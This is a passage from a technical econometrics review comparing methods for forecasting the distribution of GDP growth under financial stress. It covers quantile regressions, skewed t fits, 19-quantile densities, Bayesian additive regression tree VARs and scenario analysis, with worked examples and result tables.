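| Gaussian process | 3.08 | 37.04 |
| Nonlinear autoregression | 4.04 | 73.26 |
| Quantile regression forest | 4.44 | 44.23 |
| Implicit quantile neural network | 4.55 | 45.31 |

IQ-BART had the lowest CRPS, but it beat the linear autoregression by less than 4 percent on that measure and by less than 1 percent on the interval score. The Gaussian process had the best interval score. Flexibility alone did not help, since the three worst CRPS values came from nonlinear methods.

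The test period has 50 quarters, including those of the pandemic, so a few observations can decide the ranking. An interval that misses one outcome by 25 percentage points raises the average interval score by 5, many times the 0.28 gap between IQ-BART and the linear autoregression. On the full sample, IQ-BART's intervals were somewhat too wide, with the 50 percent interval containing 59 percent of outcomes and the 90 percent interval 93 percent. The scores are also for growth forecasts, whereas the peaks appeared in forecasts of the NFCI during a crisis that ended before the test period began.

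## Densities built from quantile regressions of US growth

IQ-BART models the quantiles of next quarter's value with trees. Policy institutions such as the International Monetary Fund use a simpler method, which estimates a linear regression for each of a few quantiles and then fits a smooth density to the predicted quantiles. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, applied it to US GDP growth and found that the lower end of the forecast falls when financial conditions tighten, while the upper end hardly moves. Their smooth density can have only one peak. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, used the same regressions without fitting that density and found several peaks in the forecasts for 2008.

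### A line for each quantile

An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome under given conditions. A quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile, such as the value that growth falls below with probability 0.05. For a probability τ, it picks the coefficients b(τ) in

Q(τ | x) = x′b(τ)

that minimise a weighted sum of errors. Each outcome above the line costs τ times its distance from the line, and each outcome below costs 1 − τ times its distance. With τ = 0.05 and 100 outcomes, the total is lowest when about five of them lie below the line. Raising the line slightly from there brings it closer to 95 outcomes, which saves 0.05 each, and takes it further from five, which costs 0.95 each. Both amounts add up to 4.75.

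In *Vulnerable Growth*, x contains a constant, current growth and the NFCI. The outcome is average annualised growth over the next quarter or the next four quarters, and the sample runs from 1973Q1 to 2015Q4. In the staff-report version (2016, revised 2017), the slope on the NFCI differs greatly between low and high quantiles, and at both ends it differs from the ordinary regression slope at the 10 percent significance level. The slope on current growth is about the same at every quantile. Growth-at-risk, in its narrow sense, is the 5 percent quantile of the forecast distribution of growth.

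The upper quantiles are stable because two effects offset each other. Tighter conditions go with a lower mean and a higher volatility, according to *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Suppose the forecast is N(3, 2²) in calm conditions and N(1, 3.2²) in tight ones. The 5 percent quantile then falls from −0.3 to −4.3, while the 95 percent quantile stays at 6.3.

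### Why the fitted curve has one peak

A few quantiles do not define a whole density. To fill in the rest, Adrian and colleagues choose, for each quarter, the skewed t distribution whose 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles come closest to the predicted ones. With z = (y − μ)/σ, its density is

f(y) = (2/σ) × t(z; ν) × T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1).

Here t is the density and T the cumulative distribution of a Student t. μ sets the location, σ the scale, ν the thickness of the tails, and α the skew. When α = 0 the distribution is an ordinary Student t, and if ν is also very large it is close to normal.

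This density has one peak whatever its parameters, so a forecaster who fits a skewed t rules out a second peak before looking at the data. Let u = z√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)), which increases with z. The first factor, t(z; ν), is then proportional to (1 − u²/(ν + 1)) raised to the power (ν + 1)/2, and the second is T(αu; ν + 1). Suppose α is positive, since the negative case is a mirror image. Where u is negative, both factors rise with u, so there is no peak. Where u is positive, the logarithms of both factors are concave in u, and so is their sum, so there can be only one peak.

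### What four quantiles can hide

Suppose the true forecast density is 0.5 N(2, 1) + 0.5 N(−2, 1). Its 5, 25, 75 and 95 percent quantiles are −3.28, −2, 2 and 3.28. The skewed t that fits these quantiles most closely is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.13. It peaks at zero growth, where the true density has its trough, and it puts the probability of growth between −1 and 1 at 0.36, when the true probability is 0.16. But its 5 percent quantile is −3.51, close to the true value, so someone who looked only at growth-at-risk would notice little of this error.

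In this example, no skewed t can match all four quantiles. The middle half of the probability covers 4 points of growth, an average density of 0.125, while the 20 percent on each side covers 1.28 points, an average density of 0.156. A skewed t has a single peak, so its density can't be lower in the middle than on both sides. A poor fit at the target quantiles is therefore a useful warning that the skewed t has the wrong shape.

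The quantiles do not always reveal two peaks. If the centres are at 1.5 and −1.5, the average density is 0.166 between the middle two quantiles and 0.156 on either side, which is compatible with one peak, even though the true density at zero is less than two thirds of its height at the peaks. Adrian and colleagues plot the fit for three quarters, including 2008Q4, and the skewed t passes through all four quantiles each time. Any gap in those forecasts must therefore lie between the quantiles they matched.

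### Nineteen quantiles instead of four

Mitchell and colleagues keep the quantile regressions and replace the second step. Their preferred version works as follows.

1. Estimate a regression for each of 19 quantiles, from 5 to 95 percent in steps of 5.
2. For the current values of growth and the NFCI, compute the 19 predicted quantiles and sort them if any are out of order.
3. Spread a probability of 5 percent evenly between each pair of neighbours.
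4. Beyond the outermost quantiles, use the tails of normal distributions that pass through the last two quantiles on each side.

The density between two neighbouring quantiles is 0.05 divided by the distance between them. Applying this rule to the exact quantiles of the example with centres at 2 and −2 recovers the trough that the skewed t misses.

| Neighbouring quantiles | Range of growth | Density from the quantiles | Average density of the fitted skewed t |
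|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 30% | −2.00 to −1.75 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 35% and 40% | −1.48 to −1.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 45% and 50% | −0.74 to 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Each quantile is linear in the NFCI, but the density can change from one peak to two as the NFCI rises. The distance between neighbouring quantiles grows or shrinks according to the difference between their slopes. If the slopes flatten gradually from the lowest quantile to the highest, tighter financial conditions stretch the lower part of the density and skew it. If the slopes change abruptly between, say, the 35 and 45 percent quantiles, those quantiles move apart and the density splits into two peaks.

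### False peaks from noisy or crossing quantiles

Dividing by a small distance magnifies errors. For a standard normal distribution, the 45, 50 and 55 percent quantiles are −0.126, 0 and 0.126, and the density is close to 0.39 in all four bands between the 40 and 60 percent quantiles. If the estimated median is 0.05 too high, the densities in those bands become 0.39, 0.28, 0.66 and 0.39, which creates a false trough and a false peak.

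With 100 observations, the median has a standard error of about 0.125, so an error of 0.05 is not unusual. Errors in neighbouring quantiles usually move together, so they partly cancel in the distance between the two. That distance still has a standard error of about 44 percent of its length with 100 observations and 14 percent with 1,000.

Crossing quantile lines cause a related problem. Suppose the 30 percent quantile is −0.6 − 1.0x and the 35 percent quantile is −0.4 − 1.1x, where x is the NFCI. At x = 0 they are 0.2 apart, so the average density between them is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. At x = 1.8 they are 0.02 apart, and the density is 2.5. Above x = 2 the lines are in the wrong order. Sorting restores the order, but just past the crossing the two quantiles are still so close that a tall spike remains. Estimated lines are most likely to cross at extreme values of the NFCI, where observations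 are scarce. False peaks are therefore a particular risk when financial conditions are tight, which is also when genuine peaks would matter most.

### Tests on known distributions

To compare the methods, Mitchell and colleagues drew samples from five known distributions and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each estimate and the true distribution. The table shows the average divergence for samples of 100; lower values are better. *Vulnerable Growth* used the kernel method as a check.

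| True distribution | 19 quantiles | Skewed t | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Negative skew | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Skew and heavy tails | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

With 1,000 observations, the 19-quantile method's errors fall to 0.00 for two peaks and 0.03 for three. The skewed t's errors stay at 0.31 and 0.25, because it can have only one peak however much data is used to fit it. The two-peaked case is easy, however, because its centres are five standard deviations apart.

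The working-paper version, *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions* (2023), also reports how often the method finds peaks that do not exist. Mitchell and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, a standard test for a single peak, to densities estimated from 1,000 samples of each distribution. The table gives the range of false rejections across the three single-peaked distributions.

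| Observations | 19 quantiles | 99 quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30–34% | 59–65% |
| 50 | 8–12% | 20–32% |
| 250 | 0% | 0% |

Using very few quantiles also makes the test unreliable. With four, it wrongly rejected a single peak in 23 percent of samples of 250 observations from a normal distribution, and it rarely detected the three-peaked distribution at any sample size. Mitchell and colleagues recommend an intermediate number such as 19.

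The regressions in these simulations contain only a constant, so they leave out the hardest part of the forecasting problem. In the US application, the shape of a crisis forecast also depends on 19 slopes for the NFCI, and few quarters with tight financial conditions are available to estimate them. Calm quarters can help, but only if each quantile is linear in the NFCI. The false-rejection rates for samples of 250 are therefore too optimistic a guide to a forecast made in 2008.

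### The US forecasts from 1973 to 2015

Mitchell and colleagues used the same data, predictors and horizons as *Vulnerable Growth*. The two methods agree closely on the tails. With both, expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst 5 percent of the distribution, varies a lot over time, while its counterpart for the best 5 percent varies much less. The means and variances are also similar.

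The one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 2008 have several peaks when built from 19 quantiles, whereas the skewed t represents the same information as a longer left tail. The dip test rejects a single peak much more often when the regressions include the NFCI, especially in recessions. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that US growth forecasts change over the business cycle mainly in their number of peaks rather than in their skew. This agrees with the kernel estimates of the joint density, which also had extra peaks in 2008.

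Several of their own results are reasons for caution. The extra peaks are weaker in forecasts made without later data. The shape of the density also changes quickly outside recessions. They suggest this may be because the NFCI is a weak predictor, so a small movement in it can change the shape a lot. The dip test also treats the estimated quantiles as known, so a rejection shows that the constructed density has more than one peak, but not that the data rule out a density with one.

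The replication code for *Vulnerable Growth* calculates the skewness and kurtosis of the skewed t only over growth rates between −15 and 10 percent. When Mitchell and colleagues removed those limits, the estimates became far more extreme. A Student t with three or fewer degrees of freedom has no finite skewness, and one with four or fewer has no finite kurtosis, so for some quarters the reported values depend on the limits chosen.

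Out-of-sample scores provide little evidence about which shape is right. Mitchell and colleagues re-estimated the regressions each quarter and scored one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 1993Q1 to 2015Q4 and one-year-ahead forecasts for 1993Q4 to 2015Q4. With the NFCI included, the skewed t had an average log score of −2.24 and a CRPS of 1.27 at one quarter, and −2.02 and 0.98 at one year. The table shows each other method's log score minus that of the skewed t, and its CRPS divided by that of the skewed t. A positive difference or a ratio below 1 means the method scored better than the skewed t.

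| Method | Log score, one quarter | CRPS, one quarter | Log score, one year | CRPS, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 quantiles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| 19 quantiles, Bayesian with strong shrinkage | +0.01 | 0.98 | +0.01 | 0.98 |
| Kernel | −0.03 | 1.03 | −0.09 | 1.04 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The largest, −0.23, adds up to 21 log points over 92 quarters. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the gaps in the log score mainly to forecasting failures in the financial crisis, and argue that periods when the density has several peaks are too rare and short to affect average scores much. That explanation is fair, but it also means the scores provide almost no evidence for the extra peaks.

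The calibration results give the new method somewhat more support. Out of sample, the test rejected the skewed t forecasts at both horizons, and the PITs of the Bayesian 19-quantile forecasts were closer to uniform. Adrian and colleagues had already found that their PITs stayed within the test bands at the lower quantiles but not in the centre, which the four matched quantiles do not cover. The same happened without the NFCI, so hidden crisis peaks are unlikely to be the whole reason. Mitchell and colleagues found better calibration across methods when they left out the NFCI.

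They also cite Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, who found several peaks in the combined density forecasts of US professional forecasters around turning points such as the Great Recession. Extra peaks are therefore not unique to quantile regressions. But a combined forecast is a mixture of individual forecasts, so it can have two peaks just because forecasters disagree about whether a recession has begun.

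### Bell curves with changing volatility

The pattern in *Vulnerable Growth* can arise even if every forecast is symmetric and has a single peak. In the earlier example of calm and tight conditions, every forecast was a bell curve, yet only the lower quantile moved. If conditions are tight a fifth of the time, growth pooled over all quarters has a skewness of about −0.5, although no single forecast is skewed.

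*Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, argues, in Mitchell and colleagues' summary, that symmetric forecast densities can explain why downside risk varies more than upside risk as well as asymmetric ones can. A Bayesian VAR with stochastic volatility, in which the size of the shocks drifts over time, can produce such symmetric densities. If volatility does not affect the mean and the coefficients are known, the model's one-step density is symmetric with one peak and fat tails. The Markov-switching model of Caldara and colleagues offers another explanation, in which the density is symmetric within each regime.

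Adrian and colleagues had themselves shown that bell curves are enough. They estimated the model

y(t+1) = γ₀ + γ₁x(t) + σ(t)ε(t+1), with ln σ(t)² = δ₀ + δ₁x(t),

where ε is a standard normal shock and x contains growth and the NFCI. It reproduced the stable upper quantile and the volatile lower one. Their main objection to the usual VARs with stochastic volatility is that volatility changes for reasons outside the model, whereas they find that it rises with financial stress. They accept that a VAR whose volatility responds to financial conditions might give densities similar to theirs.

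The dispute is therefore more about the shape of the forecast density than about whether risk rises in a crisis. If all the models fit the 5 percent quantile well, the choice of model matters little to a policymaker interested only in that quantile. It matters more for the probability of an outcome near the centre, which is the most likely result under a bell curve but unlikely under a two-peaked density.

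### How much the data say beyond the mean

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, asked whether the data can determine anything about the forecast besides its centre. They summarised a large US data set with two factors: a global factor for the movement shared by real, financial, monetary and price series, and a financial factor for the remaining movement shared by the financial series. They let the location, scale and skew of a skewed t distribution depend on both factors and on past growth, and measured the uncertainty of each estimate with data from 1975 to 2019.

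Only the mean was estimated precisely. The probability of negative growth next quarter varied a lot, but almost entirely because the mean moved. Expected shortfall relative to the mean hardly changed. Removing the financial factor had almost no visible effect on the mean, volatility, skewness or kurtosis, while removing the global factor substantially changed the mean.

The posterior for the model's scale and skew constants had two peaks, because a low centre with positive skew and a high centre with negative skew fit the data about equally well. Averaged over both peaks, US growth appeared to have no clear skew. The positive-skew peak disappeared when the sample started in 1980, so a few erratic years in the late 1970s were enough to obscure the direction of the skew.

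Data from other countries did not make the evidence clearer. In a version of the model with many individual predictors, average skew was negative in Switzerland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United States, and positive in Australia, Belgium, Canada, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. No predictor had a sizeable effect on changes in skew in more than a few countries. The one promising predictor of US volatility was the gap between the yields of top-rated corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. A one-standard-deviation rise in that gap was associated with 10 to 30 percent higher volatility, although an effect close to zero remained possible.

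A skewed t has only one peak, so these findings do not directly contradict extra peaks, but they do make precise claims about shape harder to accept. If about 45 years of data barely determine how one skew parameter varies, they are unlikely to determine the 57 coefficients of 19 quantile regressions well enough to locate a trough in the density. Mitchell and colleagues note that the differences in skew and kurtosis between their densities and the skewed t fit the finding that only the lower moments are well estimated. When they added the global and financial factors to their regressions, the forecasts became more accurate and perhaps a little more symmetric in recessions, but some still had several peaks.

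In a published comment on *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Mark Gertler accepted the forecasting result but drew a narrower conclusion from it. The financial factor leaves out everything that financial and real variables share, while most theories of financial crises are about how the two interact. The test therefore shows that financial data provide little separate early warning, but not that financial conditions are unimportant for growth. Gertler also pointed out that the United States had had only one major financial crisis since the Second World War. Credit booms do little to make up for this lack of crises in the data, since most end harmlessly. In the international data that Gertler cites, a crisis followed 4.9 percent of booms, compared with 2.8 percent of other periods.

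### Evidence from the euro area

More recent European data support the idea that financial conditions matter most for bad outcomes, but the size of the effect varies by country. Lissona and Ruiz (2025), in *Heterogeneous economic growth vulnerability across Euro Area countries under stressed scenarios*, estimated quantile regressions for Germany, France, Italy and Spain with quarterly data from 2000Q2 to 2024Q3. Their predictors are past growth and macroeconomic and financial factors, some common to all four countries and some specific to one. The table shows the coefficient on the common financial factor, which rises when conditions worsen.

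| Country | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −1.01 | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| France | −0.35 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Italy | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Spain | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.18 |

In Germany, financial stress lowers the 5 percent quantile about eight times as much as the median. In Spain, the lower tail depends mainly on macroeconomic factors. This variation is consistent with the warning of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues against generalising from one country. However, financial stress has a strong effect on the left tail in three of the four countries, which is more favourable to financial predictors than their own results.

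The European estimates rest on very few bad quarters, since only about five of the 97 next-quarter outcomes fall below the estimated 5 percent quantile. Lissona and Ruiz also replaced extreme observations, particularly those from the pandemic, with local medians, which removes some of the worst outcomes from the tail they want to measure. As in *Vulnerable Growth*, they fit a skewed t distribution to four of the quantiles, so their densities would have a single peak even if the quantile regressions implied two.

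## A regression-tree VAR under a financial stress scenario

A VAR can show how a financial shock would affect growth, inflation and employment together, which quantile regressions cannot do because they forecast growth on its own. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer used a VAR built from regression trees to ask how the US economy would have fared if financial conditions had tightened sharply in early 2018. Their one-quarter-ahead densities had long lower tails and, in the most extreme case, hints of a second peak. The trees make the model nonlinear, but in the first quarter the assumed tightening reaches the other variables only through the estimated correlation between the model's errors, not through the trees. Uncertainty about that correlation matters more when the assumed tightening is more extreme.

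### Adding up small trees

A regression tree sorts observations with yes-or-no rules and predicts a constant for each final group, or leaf. Suppose the forecast of next quarter's growth is the sum of two trees. The first contributes 1.5 if the NFCI is at most 1, and −1 otherwise. The second contributes 1 if growth this quarter is above zero, and −0.5 otherwise.

| | Growth above zero | Growth at or below zero |
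|---|---|---|
| NFCI at most 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| NFCI above 1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Tight financial conditions lower this forecast by 2.5 points regardless of current growth. The effect can be larger in a slump only if some tree splits on both the NFCI and growth. For example, a third tree could contribute −2 when the NFCI is above 1 and growth is at or below zero, and nothing otherwise. The −1.5 in the table would then become −3.5.

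BART adds up many such trees and a normal error. In *BART*, Chipman, George and McCulloch (2010) use 200 trees by default and a prior that keeps each tree small. Under this prior, a tree has two or three leaves with probability 0.83 and five or more with probability 0.03. Each leaf value has a normal prior with standard deviation R/(4√m), where R is the range of past outcomes and m is the number of trees. The sum of m leaf values then has a prior standard deviation of R/4, so its prior probability of lying between the lowest and highest outcomes in the data is 95 percent.

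The algorithm of Chipman and colleagues estimates the model one tree at a time, fitting each tree to what the others leave unexplained. It proposes a small change to the tree, such as splitting a leaf or merging two, and accepts it with a probability that depends on the fit and the prior. A full pass through all the trees gives one posterior draw of the function. Different sets of trees can add up to the same function, so only the sum has a clear meaning.

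A sum of trees is flat beyond the highest observed value of a variable, because every threshold lies within the observed range. If the NFCI has never exceeded 4, the trees give the same forecast for 4 and for 6, whereas a linear regression would extend its slope.

### Forecasts from a BART VAR

A BART VAR gives each variable its own sum of trees, with past values of all the variables as inputs. In *Tail Forecasting with Multivariate Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, Clark, Huber and colleagues (2023) tested several versions on 23 quarterly US series starting in 1973. They used five lags, 250 trees in each sum and the data available at each date. The forecasts cover 1997 to 2020.

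Their plain BART VAR has the form used throughout, y(t+1) = F(x) + e. Their preferred version, which they call fullBART, also passes some of the current quarter's shocks through trees. They combined each version with three models of the error variance: a constant, stochastic volatility, and a sum of trees.

The table shows energy scores relative to a linear VAR with stochastic volatility, and lower values are better. The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables at once, here growth, inflation and unemployment.

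| Model and horizon | Constant variance | Stochastic volatility | Tree-based variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear VAR, 1 quarter | 1.109 | 1.000 | 1.002 |
| Plain BART VAR, 1 quarter | 1.011 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| fullBART, 1 quarter | 1.035 | 1.006 | 1.007 |
| Linear VAR, 4 quarters | 1.100 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Plain BART VAR, 4 quarters | 0.972 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| fullBART, 4 quarters | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
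| Linear VAR, 12 quarters | 1.075 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Plain BART VAR, 12 quarters | 0.933 | 0.939 | 0.933 |
| fullBART, 12 quarters | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.908 |

The trees improve forecasts little one quarter ahead and more at longer horizons, including in the tails. The next table gives a version of the CRPS that puts more weight on one tail for fullBART with a tree-based variance. The scores are again relative to the linear VAR with stochastic volatility.

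| Variable and tail | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, lower | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.003 | 0.984 |
| GDP growth, upper | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.945 |
| Inflation, lower | 1.042 | 0.921 | 0.836 | 0.811 |
| Inflation, upper | 1.137 | 0.800 | 0.688 | 0.623 |
| Unemployment, lower | 0.980 | 0.995 | 1.009 | 1.031 |
| Unemployment, upper | 0.940 | 0.960 | 1.003 | 1.032 |

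The largest gains were for high inflation two or three years ahead. The trees made almost no difference at any horizon for the lower tail of growth, the main concern of the growth-at-risk literature. The only recession tail where they helped was high unemployment, at horizons of up to a year.

To test whether the gains came from the shape of the densities, Clark and colleagues shifted every density so that its mean matched that of the linear benchmark. Twelve quarters ahead, this cut fullBART's advantage from 9.2 to 3.3 percent, so better central forecasts account for almost two thirds of the original advantage. One quarter ahead, fullBART's shifted densities scored 1.0 percent worse than the benchmark. The scores therefore provide no evidence that the shapes fullBART produces one step ahead improve its forecasts, although a 24-year average could hide a gain confined to a few crisis quarters.

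### Why changing volatility matters less

Holding the error variance constant reduces the linear VAR's accuracy by about 10 percent but reduces the BART models' accuracy little or not at all at horizons of a year or more. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the flexible mean. A linear model's single variance has to cover both calm and turbulent periods, whereas BART's intervals barely changed when the variance was modeled differently.

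A tree can widen a forecast even though the error variance is constant. Suppose n past quarters fall in a leaf, the error variance is s² and the prior variance of the leaf value is φ. In a model with one tree, the posterior variance of the leaf value is

1 / (n/s² + 1/φ).

A leaf's value is estimated much less precisely from two crisis quarters than from 150 quarters. When current conditions fall in the small leaf, the expected outcome varies more across posterior draws, which widens the forecast distribution. In this study, the average tree had just over two leaves, and its largest leaf held about 165 of roughly 190 quarters.

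Parameter uncertainty can therefore make forecasts from a BART VAR with constant variance look volatile. Simulations provide some evidence that this doesn't distort the mean. When Clark and colleagues generated data from linear models with changing volatility, BART with constant variance still recovered the true mean function. However, adding stochastic volatility improved both BART versions by almost 3 percent one quarter ahead, so the trees don't fully replace it at the shortest horizon.

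Clark and colleagues also compared fullBART's forecasts with those of a linear approximation to the same model to see when the trees matter. The forecasts were close in calm periods and far apart during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

### Unemployment forecasts with two peaks

Clark and colleagues studied financial conditions by producing forecasts that each assumed one of 21 values for the NFCI, from the lowest to the highest on record. For 2008Q4 and 2009Q1, fullBART's one-quarter-ahead densities for unemployment had two clear peaks even when the assumed conditions were favourable. Tighter assumed conditions moved the mean somewhat and made the densities much wider. A linear VAR with a tree-based variance also gave non-Gaussian densities for these quarters, but in that model tighter conditions mostly widened the density or stretched one tail and hardly moved the mode.

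The rule that a known model with additive Gaussian shocks gives a bell-shaped one-step density does not apply to fullBART. For the second variable in the system, its equation is

y₂(t+1) = f₂(x) + g₂(e₁) + e₂,

where e₁ is the shock to the first variable and g₂ is another sum of trees. Later equations include the shocks to all earlier variables. A step function of a normal shock takes separate values with different probabilities, so the density is a mixture even when every parameter is known.

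Suppose the first shock is to growth, with a standard deviation of 1, and y₂ is unemployment. Let g₂ be 1 percentage point when the growth shock is below −1, and zero otherwise, and let e₂ have a standard deviation of 0.25. The one-step density for unemployment is then

0.84 N(f₂, 0.25²) + 0.16 N(f₂ + 1, 0.25²),

which has two peaks. In the staircase example of a known threshold, a shock needed a quarter to pass through the nonlinear function. Here it does so within the quarter. The published densities also average over posterior draws, so they do not show whether the peaks come from these steps or from disagreement between draws.

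Pfarrhofer and Stelzer's model is more restrictive than fullBART because its trees determine only the mean and its errors are additive and Gaussian. A second peak in the first quarter of their forecast therefore needs a different explanation.

### Hard and soft constraints

Pfarrhofer and Stelzer distinguish two ways to impose a scenario. A hard constraint fixes a variable at an exact value, while a soft constraint keeps it within a range. The hard case has a simple formula. Take one posterior draw, and let F_y and F_f be its predictions for growth and the NFCI. Their errors are jointly normal. If the scenario sets the NFCI to r, growth has the density

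N(F_y + b(r − F_f), s²),

where b is the covariance of the two errors divided by the variance of the NFCI error, and s² is the variance of the growth error that remains after allowing for the NFCI error. This is the two-variable case of the general formula in Pfarrhofer and Stelzer. If b is −2, an NFCI one point above its prediction lowers expected growth by two points.

For a soft constraint, they first draw the restricted variable from a truncated normal distribution and then apply the same formula with the drawn value as r. If the allowed range is far from the model's prediction, almost all draws fall close to the nearest limit. Suppose the model predicts an NFCI of −0.7 with an error standard deviation of a third, and the scenario requires a value between 2 and 4. The lower limit is about eight standard deviations above the prediction, where the normal density falls so steeply that the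 average draw is about 2.04. A forecaster who chose this range to cover moderate to severe stress would in practice be assuming a value of about 2.

When a scenario covers several quarters, the paper's method applies the constraints one quarter at a time. Traditional methods also let later constraints affect earlier quarters. If unemployment jumps in the third quarter of a scenario, a traditional method will usually raise it somewhat in the second. In simulated linear data, the two approaches gave nearly identical forecasts when the series were moderately persistent, but the forecasts differed in some cases when persistence was high.

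Pfarrhofer and Stelzer applied soft constraints to the Federal Reserve's 2024 bank stress test, restricting unemployment, consumer price inflation and the ten-year bond yield from 2024Q1 to 2027Q1. In the severe recession scenario, industrial production fell at a rate of about 10 percent at its worst in both the linear VAR and the BART VAR with constant variance, and about 6 percent in a BART VAR that allows for outlier quarters. Employment fell about twice as much in the constant-variance BART VAR as in either of the other models. They say the outlier version gives milder results because it treats several unusual quarters as noise, while the constant-variance version uses them as information about how the economy behaves.

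### The 2018 scenario

For the financial stress scenario, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer estimated the constant-variance version on data from 1976Q1 to 2017Q4, so the sample includes the 2008 crisis but the scenario starts from calm conditions. They fixed the NFCI at about 1, 3 or 6 in 2018Q1 and left it unrestricted afterwards. The index is measured roughly in standard deviations, and they describe 3 as comparable to the financial crisis.

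The 5th percentile of GDP growth for 2018Q1 was about −5 percent at an annual rate with the NFCI at 1, −10 percent at 3 and −20 percent at 6. The upper tail stayed fairly stable. Inflation and employment growth showed a similar pattern. The effects on GDP and inflation faded quickly, while those on employment lasted longer.

At an NFCI of 6, most of the density for employment growth was centred near −3 percent, with a smaller local peak near −5. The density for inflation looked similar. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer relate these hints of multimodality to the peaks in the kernel estimates of Adrian and colleagues. They add that such features can arise even one step ahead, for example because of the initial conditions of the nonlinear mean function.

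The inflation result conflicts with the earlier study by Clark and colleagues, in which tighter financial conditions raised the upper tail of inflation and left the lower tail almost unchanged. In the 2018 scenario, tighter conditions lowered the lower tail and left the upper tail almost unchanged. The two studies use different price indices, periods and versions of the model, and Clark and colleagues fixed the NFCI over the whole forecast horizon. Even so, the disagreement about direction suggests that the data contain little information about how financial stress affects inflation.

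### What the initial conditions can explain

Initial conditions enter through F, whose inputs are the values of the variables up to 2017Q4. These inputs don't depend on whether the NFCI is set to 1, 3 or 6, so F_y and F_f each have the same posterior distribution in all three scenarios. Only r changes, and in the first quarter it enters only through the term b(r − F_f). Initial conditions alone therefore cannot explain why the hints of a second peak appear as the assumed NFCI rises.

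The draws of F are also unlikely to disagree at this starting point. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer chose the period partly because it was uneventful, and the sample contains many similar quarters. If the draws did fall into separate groups there, the forecast without the scenario should show signs of it too.

Initial conditions do matter in one respect, because they determine F_f and therefore how surprising the scenario is. If the predicted NFCI is −0.7 from a calm start, a value of 3 is a shock of 3.7 points, but if the prediction is 2.5 in the middle of a crisis, the shock is only 0.5 points. The uncertain coefficient b then multiplies a much smaller shock, so uncertainty about b has less effect on the forecast.

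From the second quarter onwards, the extreme NFCI value of 6 is a lag, so it enters F, and the trees respond to it as they would to the highest value in the sample. The growth figures for the first quarter are not limited in this way. Their 5th percentile reached −20 percent, although the worst quarter in the sample had growth of about −9 percent at an annual rate. Trees with a prior tied to past outcomes would be unlikely to produce such a low figure. It comes from multiplying the linear coefficient b by a very large surprise.

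### How an extreme assumption magnifies uncertainty

In each posterior draw, b is close to the slope from regressing that draw's growth errors on its NFCI errors over T quarters. By the usual regression formula, this slope has a standard error of s/(σ√T), where σ is the standard deviation of the NFCI error. Suppose the scenario puts the NFCI k error standard deviations away from its prediction, so that r − F_f = kσ. Uncertainty about b then adds a spread of

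kσ × s/(σ√T) = ks/√T

to the centre of the growth forecast. The total standard deviation is about s√(1 + k²/T).

The sample has 168 quarters, and √168 is about 13. With k = 3, uncertainty about b adds a spread of about 0.2s and raises the total standard deviation by less than 3 percent. With k = 20, it adds 1.5s and raises the total by 84 percent. A scenario three error standard deviations from the forecast is therefore almost as reliable as an ordinary forecast, while one at 20 depends heavily on an imprecisely estimated coefficient.

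A linear example shows how much of the published pattern could arise this way. Suppose the model predicts growth of 2.5 percent and an NFCI of −0.7, with σ = 1/3 and s = 2.4 points. NFCI values of 1, 3 and 6 then correspond to k of about 5, 11 and 20. In case A, each error standard deviation of tightening lowers expected growth by 0.7 points, and the uncertainty about that effect follows the regression formula. In case B, the effect is 0.45 points and the uncertainty is twice as large. The inputs are hypothetical, chosen to roughly match the published percentiles.

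| Assumed NFCI | Published 5th percentile | Case A, 5th and 95th percentiles | Case B, 5th and 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about −5 | −5.2 and 3.2 | −4.7 and 5.2 |
| 3 | about −10 | −10.4 and 0.0 | −10.2 and 5.3 |
| 6 | about −20 | −18.8 and −4.2 | −19.3 and 6.3 |

Both cases roughly reproduce the lower percentiles, but only case B also has a stable upper tail. In case B, the centre falls and the spread grows as the scenario becomes more extreme, and these effects nearly cancel at the 95th percentile. A linear model with symmetric densities can therefore produce tails that move by different amounts. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer show only the BART VAR in this scenario, so we cannot tell from their results how different a linear VAR's forecasts would have been.

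Another of their exercises suggests that the effects of a shock are only modestly nonlinear in its size. They traced shocks to the excess bond premium, the part of corporate borrowing costs that default risk does not explain. After rescaling, adverse shocks of different sizes had nearly the same effects on output and employment. The sign mattered more, with a large adverse shock lowering employment almost twice as much as a favourable shock of the same size raised it. These responses are averages over all starting quarters, and the model makes the initial impact proportional to the size of the shock, so the exercise doesn't rule out stronger nonlinearity from a particular starting quarter.

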